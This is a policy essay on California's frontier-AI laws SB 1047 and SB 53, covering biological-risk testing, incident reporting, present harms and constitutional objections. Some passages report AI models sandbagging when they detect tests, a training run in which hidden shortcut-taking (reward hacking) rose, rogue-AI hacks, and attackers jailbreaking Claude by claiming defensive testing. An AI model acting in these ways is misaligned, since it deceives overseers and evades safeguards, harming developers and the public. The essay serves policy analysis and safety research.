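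The first public accusation of a violation came in February 2026 and concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company released it without the safeguards its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance".

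Either OpenAI's reading is right and the framework was unclear on an important point, or the company broke its own rule. Under the voluntary system, the dispute would have ended with both sides issuing statements, but SB 53 lets the Attorney General take it to court. SB 1047's yearly audits would probably have made the case easier to decide.

The break-in at Hugging Face that July exposed a bigger gap. State officials concluded that it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law's definition, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious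 injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers had limited some categories to incidents that caused actual harm, so the law excluded many of the near misses that would have been most useful to learn from.

California therefore had to ask OpenAI for the details. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state's November lawsuit accuses the company of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The public will also have to wait for a fuller picture of the incidents SB 53 does cover, since the state's first yearly summary isn't due until January 2027.

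Supporters of SB 53's approach have noticed the same weakness. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends trusting companies to design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. It calls the law a critical first step, but argues that California should build up independent testing and make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

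Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom was also considering the three duties in the bill that no company had promised to accept: audits, shutdown and prompt incident reports. On September 18, 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend whether to require independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Two months later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

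## Was safety testing mature enough to support legal duties? Testing for help with biological weapons

SB 1047 would have turned the companies' promise to test their models into a legal duty, and opponents doubted that the tests were good enough. The bill's final text left the choice of tests to the developer and set no pass mark. Developers would have had to test for several critical harms, including a biological weapon that causes mass casualties. Asking volunteers to build such a weapon would be unethical, so developers use substitutes, such as harmless laboratory work that requires similar knowledge and skill.

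### How a developer tests for biological risk

A developer usually begins with question sets, because they cost little to run and anyone who has the questions can repeat the test. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical problems that come up in virology laboratories. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on it. A low score is good evidence that a model can't help much, if the testers tried hard to get its best answers. A high score is harder to interpret because, although it shows that the model knows a lot, a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss wrong answers.

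The developer may then bring in specialists to question the model at length, who can follow up vague answers and judge whether the advice would work in practice. But the result depends on who the specialists are, and outsiders can't easily repeat the test. Wiener used this kind of evidence in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, quoting a tester who thought AI tools had "gone from absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". That was a fair warning, but a legislator or judge couldn't tell from it how much danger the tools added.

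A trial with participants comes closer to answering the question the law raised. Researchers randomly divide beginners into two groups, give only one group access to AI models, and compare the results. They call the difference "uplift". These trials are slow and expensive, and they test only the models and people available at the time.

Finally, the developer has to judge its safeguards. Testers try to get dangerous help past the model's filters and record how much time and skill it takes. If they fail for two weeks, the filters are probably good enough to stop an impatient amateur, but someone who keeps trying for months may still find a way through.

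### Two trials with different results

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped lab with a series of goals but no instructions. The core tasks, which together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

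Four people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). In the group with models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, though chance could explain that gap. A larger share of the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

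This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the tasks turned out to be much harder than the researchers had planned for. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, it would have needed roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect was therefore unlikely, but the data fit a doubling about as well as they fit no effect.

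A second trial found a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with LLMs beat experts without them, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

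Both trials used models from the same period, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that knowing what to do in a laboratory is much easier than doing it. A developer would have concluded that its model was dangerous if it had run only the computer trial, but might have concluded that the model was fairly safe if it had run only the laboratory trial.

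But poor manual skill explains less of the laboratory result than it first seemed to. In the DNA task, the researchers had recorded 56 people in the AI group as ordering the right materials, and only 12 of them finished. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found that many people had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and the models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

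A new trial might therefore find more uplift. Trial results go out of date quickly, which is a problem for any law that relies on them. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time all three companies had released newer models. A developer can hardly run an eight-week trial before every release, so it has to estimate a new model's effect from trials of older ones and from quicker tests.

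### Deciding on inconclusive evidence

Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, a month before the laboratory trial began. Its policy called for stronger safeguards if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain biological and similar weapons. In Anthropic's own small trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet, according to the model's system card. Anthropic had not established that the model could help that much, but it couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent that July.

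Adding filters seems a sensible response to weak evidence, because unnecessary filters would block some honest biologists, while leaving out necessary ones could lead to deaths. The developer's decision supports Wiener's side of the argument by showing that a company can act responsibly on inconclusive tests. It also helps the opponents a little, since another company could have judged the same results too weak to justify filters.

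Even a perfect trial wouldn't have shown a developer whether a risk was "unreasonable", because the risk also depends on how many people will try to make a weapon, which no laboratory can measure. Suppose, to use invented figures, that ten people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. On average, one succeeds every hundred years. A model that makes success 1.4 times as likely shortens that to 71 years, and one that makes it 2.6 times as likely shortens it to 38. If a hundred people try each year, all three intervals are ten times shorter.

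### Models that recognise a test

Testing also relies on a model behaving the same way during an evaluation as it does afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues reported growing evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so a test might underestimate the harm a model could do once released. In a biology test, a model might give worse answers than it could. Developers can reduce this risk by training the model further to bring out its abilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but they can't be sure they have brought out all of them.

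Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If the model writes that it is probably in a test and should do badly, they will at least know. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) shows how easily a developer can spoil this evidence. During one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought that the model had improved. The run did not involve biology, but a developer that made the same mistake could no longer trust its model's reasoning in a biology test either.

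Another approach is interpretability, the study of the numbers a model computes while it works. Anthropic's team has made progress in translating this activity into text, and the company uses such tools in its monitoring. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. So developers still have to judge a model mostly by what it does in tests.

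### The objection in 2024

In the letter that House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and argued that no standardised evaluations existed that would let a developer confidently confirm that a system could cause a critical harm. This was true, and still largely true the following June, when Bommasani and colleagues called evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc" and found no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities.

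The objection was strongest against the July text, the version Lofgren was responding to, which required tests that gave "reasonable assurance". The trials of 2025 suggest that no such test existed for biology. A developer could meet the final text's standard of reasonable care with imperfect tests, if they were about as good as the field allowed.

Lofgren also wrote that the bill required companies to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, and that this guidance did not yet exist. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to House Democrats from the bill's supporters, said both claims were wrong, and they mostly were. The final text only required developers to "consider" guidance from NIST and others, and its list of factors for courts to weigh in judging reasonable care didn't mention such guidance. NIST had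 also published a draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024. But the draft was a general guide to good practice. It advised developers to measure the risk of misuse before release but gave them no standard test for biological weapons or score that would count as safe, so Lofgren was right that there was a gap in the guidance.

The California Chamber of Commerce saw a catch-22 in the bill's timing. To claim the limited duty exemption before training, a developer had to give reasonable assurance that its model would not come close to having a hazardous capability, allowing for whatever other people might later do to it. No test can show this about a model that doesn't exist yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed this problem in June by abolishing the exemption. The amended bill required a developer to describe before training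 how it would test the model, but not to predict the results.

In July, Anthropic still thought the requirement asked too much, because training can take months and a developer can't list every test in repeatable detail before it starts. The final text kept the requirement but let developers change their procedures along the way. Anthropic's smaller concern was that the July text could be read as banning outside testers from trying a model until someone had tested it. The final text avoided this by exempting "reasonable evaluation" from the duties that applied before use.

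Anthropic's letter is good evidence for both sides. Anthropic had found ambiguities in its own policy, but it had applied the policy to two major launches and called it effective and "a reasonable burden" for any company that could afford to train a covered model. It objected to the state enforcing the details of the tests, but had no doubt that companies should run them.

### Would a moving standard have left the question to the courts?

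Supporters answered that the standard of reasonable care adjusts to what is possible at the time. Zvi wrote that under that standard, "no one ever has to 'prove' anything". Wiener added that the bill could develop along with the field because it referred to industry best practices and NIST's work.

Suppose three developers each release a model in 2026 that scores very well on virology questions. The first runs no further tests. The second brings in specialists, runs a small trial with an unclear result, and adds filters. The third gets the same unclear result but adds no filters. A court could decide the first two cases without settling any scientific dispute, because the first developer did much less than its leading competitors and the second did roughly what Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

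The third case is much harder. The state's expert would cite the computer trial, the developer's expert would cite the laboratory trial, and both would be describing good research. Under the moving standard, a judge who knows less about virology than either expert would have to decide between them, so the standard doesn't answer Lofgren's objection in this case.

Courts often handle disagreements like this in medical cases, but usually after someone has been hurt, when they know what went wrong. SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General ask for an injunction before any harm, so a judge might have had to decide within weeks whether an unclear result justified keeping a model off the market. A cautious judge would probably have refused, because the state would have had to show a serious threat. Immature science would then have made the law too weak more often than too harsh.

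The reply about reasonable care also left out one provision. The bill banned release if there was an unreasonable risk, and the wording of the ban did not mention the developer's care. Under a literal reading, a developer could have tested its model as well as anyone knew how, honestly misjudged the result, and still broken the law. A court might have softened this by asking what the developer could have known. But Lofgren's criticism applies better to this clause than to the rest of the final text, because the clause depends on the true risk, which the tests can't yet measure.

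Anthropic's July proposal to hold companies responsible only after a catastrophe would also have relied on courts. Judges would have had better evidence by then, and developers would have had more freedom to experiment. But unless the danger was already imminent, nobody could have challenged a plainly inadequate test until it had contributed to mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

The yearly audits were probably premature. Starting in January 2026, an auditor would have had to decide whether a developer's testing met the standard of reasonable care. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the next bill, proposed waiting until 2030 so that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" could grow. It also proposed that auditors check only whether developers had followed their own protocols, which is a much easier job.

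Another argument for the bill is that a duty to test creates demand for better tests. This is plausible, since companies that could lose a lawsuit over poor testing have a reason to pay for research. The evidence so far is mixed. The laboratory trial went ahead without SB 1047, partly with money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but it was only one trial and it was too small. A legal duty might have led developers to fund several larger trials. It might also have led every developer to copy the cheapest test its competitors used, because courts would have compared developers with each other.

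Wiener told Lofgren that if lawmakers insisted on waiting for completely clear standards, they would "never enact any legislation at all". Clear standards were indeed a long way off. Newsom, who vetoed the bill partly because it lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", agreed in the same message that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe. But "never" was too strong, because a legislature can act on immature science without making anyone's liability depend on it. SB 53 did this a year later by requiring developers to publish their testing methods and results without setting a standard for them. These disclosures produce evidence about which tests work, though a developer can comply by disclosing a poor one.

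Official guidance has improved since 2024, but it still doesn't define a passing result. NIST published a second draft of its misuse guidance in January 2025. A year later it issued draft practices for automated benchmark tests, which cover question sets but not trials with people. The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and the accompanying code of practice lists question sets, adversarial testing and human uplift studies among the suitable methods. Like SB 1047's standard, this one changes as testing methods improve, but a specialist body, the EU's AI Office, supervises it. Lawmakers removed the specialist regulator from SB 1047 in August 2024, which made the bill less threatening to companies but left more of the scientific questions to generalist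 judges.

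## Speculative harms or present ones? The exchange between Lofgren and Wiener

Lofgren objected to the bill's priorities as well as its reliance on immature tests. In a letter of August 7, 2024, published by House Science Committee Democrats, she called SB 1047 "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She wanted laws to address dangers that were already observable, including misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses.

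Wiener replied four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that the bill dealt with "very tangible risks", such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the power grid or the banks. He added that California's legislature usually considers bills one at a time and doesn't expect any single bill to solve a whole problem. He then listed nine other AI bills.

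"Existential" was the wrong word for the bill's text. An existential risk threatens humanity's survival, whereas the bill's definition of critical harm included mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Lofgren's suspicion had some basis, because the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliate co-sponsored the bill, had organised a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. But a court would have applied the bill's definition, regardless of the sponsors' concerns.

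The debate mixed together four claims, though someone could accept any one of them and reject the rest. The claims were that focusing on catastrophes takes attention away from other problems, that such catastrophes are unlikely, that there is too little evidence for them, and that lawmakers should wait until harm has occurred.

### What became of the nine bills

| Bill | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
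| AB 1836 | Digital replicas of dead celebrities | Law |
| AB 1856 | Sexual deepfakes | Failed, but the similar SB 926 became law |
| AB 2355 | Labels on AI-made political advertisements | Law |
| AB 2655 | Election deepfakes on large platforms | Law, blocked by a court in 2025 |
| AB 2839 | Deceptive election material | Law, struck down in 2025 |
| AB 2930 | Discrimination by automated decision tools | Failed |
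| AB 3211 | Marking of AI-generated content | Failed |
| SB 933 | AI-generated images of child abuse | Failed, but the similar AB 1831 became law |
| SB 942 | Tools for detecting AI-generated content | Law |

Five of the nine bills became law. Newsom signed the three election bills on September 17, according to the governor's office's *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (2024). MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* includes the other two among the 18 AI bills he signed.

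A federal judge blocked two of the five laws in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) blocked AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal liability shield for websites. Later that month, the same judge struck down AB 2839 for violating free speech. California appealed, and the case was still before the Ninth Circuit in March 2026, when the free-speech group FIRE and the think tank TechFreedom filed *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026).

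The state did worst at addressing discrimination. AB 2930 originally covered employment, housing, finance, insurance and health care. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, withdrew it after a Senate committee limited it to employment, where state agencies were already drafting rules. LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation* reports that she tried again with AB 1018 but had to postpone it.

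None of the nine bills dealt with job losses or the environment, and Wiener didn't claim in his letter that they did. He answered Lofgren well on deepfakes and much less well on discrimination, but he didn't answer her on the other two subjects.

### Does one law crowd out another?

Lawmakers, journalists and enforcement staff have limited time, and a bill about biological weapons takes up more of it than a bill about rental applications. If, for example, the Attorney General's office had ten lawyers who understood AI and four of them spent their days reading safety protocols, only six would have been left for consumer fraud.

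From the timing in 2024, it looks at first as if SB 1047 crowded out AB 2930, a bill on automated decisions. SB 1047 passed its last vote on August 29. Two days later, about 15 minutes before the session ended, AB 2930 went to the inactive file, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024). In 2025 the legislature again passed a bill on catastrophic risk, SB 53, and put off one on automated decisions.

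But a likelier explanation is that the discrimination bills had more people to satisfy, because a law on automated decisions affects thousands of employers, banks and landlords, while SB 1047 affected a handful of AI developers. Wiener also pointed out that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed some or all of the other nine bills, so defeating it would not have reduced their opposition to the rest.

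In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed about 10,800 people in the US and Britain different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Legislators may respond differently because they have limited time to consider bills. Still, Newsom signed 18 AI bills in the year of SB 1047, so attention to catastrophic risk can't have severely crowded out other AI legislation.

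### How unlikely is too unlikely?

The trade group NetChoice called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical" in *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), noting that nobody had misused a model to cause mass casualties. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gives this argument some support, because its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed even though it had money, laboratories and trained scientists. A chatbot supplies only part of the skill needed for such an attack and none of the equipment.

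The usual reply is that an unlikely event can still deserve attention if it is bad enough. Expected-value reasoning applies the P × L of Learned Hand's formula to a whole law. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 100,000 people, and a law reduces this chance by a tenth. The law would save an average of ten lives a year. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13 million at the time, so the benefit would be worth about $130 million a year. If ten companies each spent $5 million on compliance, the law would cost $50 million, less than half its benefit.

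All of these inputs except the value of a life are invented, and the answer depends on them. At a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the same law would be worth only $13 million and cost nearly four times that. It would break even at about 1 in 2,600.

Critics of this reasoning say that made-up probabilities can justify anything. Somebody could claim that a rule has a one in a billion chance of saving all eight billion people on Earth. That comes to eight expected lives saved, worth about $104 million, though nobody knows whether the chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion. Philosophers call the extreme version "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. An opponent of regulation could just as easily invent a tiny chance that the rule delays a cure for every disease.

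This is a strong objection to arguments that rest on a tiny probability of human extinction. It is weaker against SB 1047, because the harms the bill addressed were large but limited. The break-even figure also narrows the argument to whether the yearly risk is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. In 2024, well-informed people could honestly disagree about that for biological weapons.

Cyberattacks had already caused disasters on this scale, contrary to the claim that they were unlikely. In February 2024, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, cost its parent company about $3 billion over the year. The White House estimated the damage from the 2017 NotPetya malware at $10 billion. As far as anyone knows, criminals and governments carried out both attacks without AI models, so the uncertainty was whether models would make such attacks more common.

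### What was known in 2024

Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. On biology, the best studies of the time supported this. In a RAND study published in January 2024, small teams spent seven weeks planning biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. In an OpenAI study the same month, 50 experts and 50 students completed biology tasks. With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy and students scored 0.25 higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

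Two other results sounded more alarming but were weaker evidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an exercise at MIT in which students with no special training used chatbots to identify four possible pandemic pathogens within an hour. The exercise had no comparison group using a search engine. The committee also mentions researchers who, in 2022, reversed a drug-discovery system so that it rewarded toxicity, and got 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours. That system was small and specialised, and fell far below SB 1047's thresholds.

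Researchers at the University of Illinois reported in April 2024 that a GPT-4 agent could exploit 13 of 15 known software flaws when given a published description of each, but only one without the descriptions. That February, Microsoft and OpenAI had found state-backed hackers using language models, mostly for research, translation and simple programming.

So Lofgren described the evidence fairly, but it was changing fast, and Wiener was right about the direction. On September 12, OpenAI raised its rating of biological and similar risks from low to medium for its new o1 models because it thought they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Newsom vetoed the bill 17 days later.

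Bommasani and colleagues later divided AI's risks by the strength of the evidence, following an international scientific report. Scams, sexual deepfakes, bias and privacy violations had clearly caused harm. The evidence on biological attacks, AI-assisted hacking, loss of control and large-scale job losses was unclear but growing, although Lofgren had listed workforce displacement as demonstrable.

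### The evidence since the veto

The biological danger from AI models is better documented than it was in 2024, but it is still unproven. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic took precautions with Claude Opus 4 a month later. But the two trials of novices had conflicting results, and nobody has publicly linked a biological attack to an AI model.

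Hacking is different because attackers have used models in real operations. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November, it described a larger campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work against about 30 targets, while people made a few important decisions. The attackers got into only a few targets, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

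Anthropic told Newsom in August 2024 that serious misuse might arrive "in as little as 1-3 years", and the second campaign began about 13 months later. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, so this isn't an independent test of its forecast, but the company had little commercial reason to invent a Chinese break-in carried out with Claude.

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

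Defenders also benefit, if they can keep up. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, as Krebs on Security reported that month in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Smaller projects have struggled. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) covers a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers.

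On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies wrote that they had told the US government first, were withholding their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

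Calling the cyber risk hypothetical is no longer reasonable. The announcement also helps the bill's opponents a little, since both companies found the weaknesses during testing and handled them cautiously without SB 1047. But a less careful developer might have released the model first.

### Has any event been a critical harm?

No publicly known event has clearly met the definition in the bill's final text. The 2025 intrusions caused no known deaths and far less than $500 million in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face also fell far short. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the cryptographic discovery, probably erasing more than $500 million on paper, but the definition required damage from a cyberattack, and no attack had occurred.

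The hardest case is a 2026 American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during a campaign in which Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) cites officials who blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The system reportedly ran Claude. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and Anthropic's chief executive has said that a human makes the final decision. The deaths would surely count as mass casualties, but the bill also required that a covered model had caused or materially enabled them, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

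### Should laws wait for harm?

Lawmakers who act after a disaster know what went wrong. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The rule fitted the problem well. A law passed before any disaster may guard against the wrong danger and remain in force for decades. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised Newsom for the veto and repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data".

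The drug law also shows the danger of waiting for evidence, because the evidence in that case was more than 100 deaths. A pandemic could kill far more people before anyone passed a law, and damages paid afterward wouldn't bring them back. Lawmakers can repeal a precaution that proves unnecessary, although the money and time spent on it would be lost.

Bommasani and colleagues take the same side, citing the early internet. Experts were warning about weak computer security by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, disabled or infected 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines in a day, and by then the insecure design was hard to change. But people looking for past examples tend to remember the warnings that came true. In 1976 the US government also set strict safety guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, then relaxed them within a few years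 as the danger came to seem smaller. That approach is a good model for early rules, though agency guidelines are much easier to relax than a statute.

Delay can also do irreparable harm. If a safety rule delays a model that would have helped find a medicine, some patients die waiting. This is a serious argument against a long ban, but SB 1047 mostly required testing, records and reports, which would have delayed a safe model by weeks at most if the developer had planned ahead. Newsom also acted without waiting for harm, ordering agencies on the day of the veto to expand their work on potential catastrophes (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024).

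### The attorneys general and ChatGPT

The best recent evidence for Lofgren's side is a set of lawsuits about ordinary conversations. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". If even a few of the allegations are true, chatbots have contributed to more known deaths through private conversations than through any of the weapons named in SB 1047.

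The bill would have done almost nothing about this. Its testing and safeguard requirements covered critical harm, and its ban on misleading statements covered the safety protocol, so the ban would not have applied to a false claim that ChatGPT was suitable for children. A death could have led to a civil penalty only if the developer's violation of the bill had caused it, and failing to test a model for biological weapons risks, for example, would not cause a suicide.

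A judge would probably not have counted suicides encouraged by a chatbot as "mass casualties" under SB 1047, even if there were many. A lawyer could also have added up the deaths and argued that they qualified, since encouraging a suicide is a crime in California and critical harm included mass casualties from crime-like conduct by a model under little oversight. But the bill allowed for a "series" only in its clause on cyberattacks, which suggests that "mass casualties" meant something closer to a single disaster.

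Neither Lofgren's list of present harms nor Wiener's nine bills mentioned chatbots that encourage suicide. The 14-year-old in the Character Technologies case had died that February, but his mother didn't sue until October. Wiener's approach of addressing harms one bill at a time worked here, but only after people had died. California passed a separate law, SB 243, which since January 2026 has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

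## Should a state regulate frontier AI? The constitutional and federal objections

When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, it accepted that states could pass laws about deepfakes and bias in hiring, but it wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. Andreessen Horowitz went further and argued that the Constitution did not let California pass the bill. The two objections need separate answers, because a law can be unwise even if the state has the power to pass it.

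### The limit on laws that burden interstate trade

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly stops states from favouring their own businesses over outsiders. SB 1047 treated a developer in Dallas the same as one in San Francisco, so Andreessen Horowitz relied on a test for even-handed laws.

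The test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a company to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona, although the company already had a packing plant just over the border in California. Complying would have required a new plant costing about $200,000. The Supreme Court sided with the company, holding that an even-handed law with a legitimate local purpose is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

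Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that a majority of the Court had recently reaffirmed this view in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). That is correct, but the businesses challenging the state law lost. California had banned the sale of pork from farms that kept breeding pigs in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers there had to make most of the changes. The Court let the law stand by five votes to four, and the justices divided on two questions.

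| Justices | Can judges weigh costs against benefits of this kind? | Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Let the suit continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | No |
| Barrett | No | Yes | No |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six justices answered yes to the first question and five to the second, but only four answered yes to both, so the suit failed.

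A challenge to SB 1047 might have done better on the first question. Barrett thought that a judge cannot compare farmers' money with the moral value of treating pigs well, but judges have more experience comparing money with physical safety. In 1981, for example, the Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot double trailers because the state could not show that they were more dangerous than the shorter trucks it allowed. An opponent of SB 1047 could similarly have pointed to the weak evidence of danger in 2024.

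The burden would have been harder to prove. The pork producers alleged that the law would raise farmers' costs by about 9 percent, and four justices found even that insufficient. The hypothetical $5 million a year used earlier as the cost of SB 1047 would have added a much smaller percentage, even to a $150 million training budget. The developer's best reply is that a farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for everybody else, but nobody would train a second $150 million model just for one state, so California's rules would have shaped the model that the whole country used. That would have given the law an unusually wide reach, but it wouldn't have made testing more expensive.

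Andreessen Horowitz called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil", partly because federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. But those laws punish attackers and don't make developers take precautions, as SB 1047 would have. If the bill had prevented even one attack on California's power grid, the benefit would have exceeded many years of its costs. A court would probably have upheld the bill.

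### A developer in Texas

A Texas developer that wants customers in California is in much the same position as the pig farmers. In the pork case, all nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if, in practice, it controls business in other states. But the pork law applied to pork sold in California, while SB 1047 applied to anybody who trained a covered model. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the July text did not specify any connection to California.

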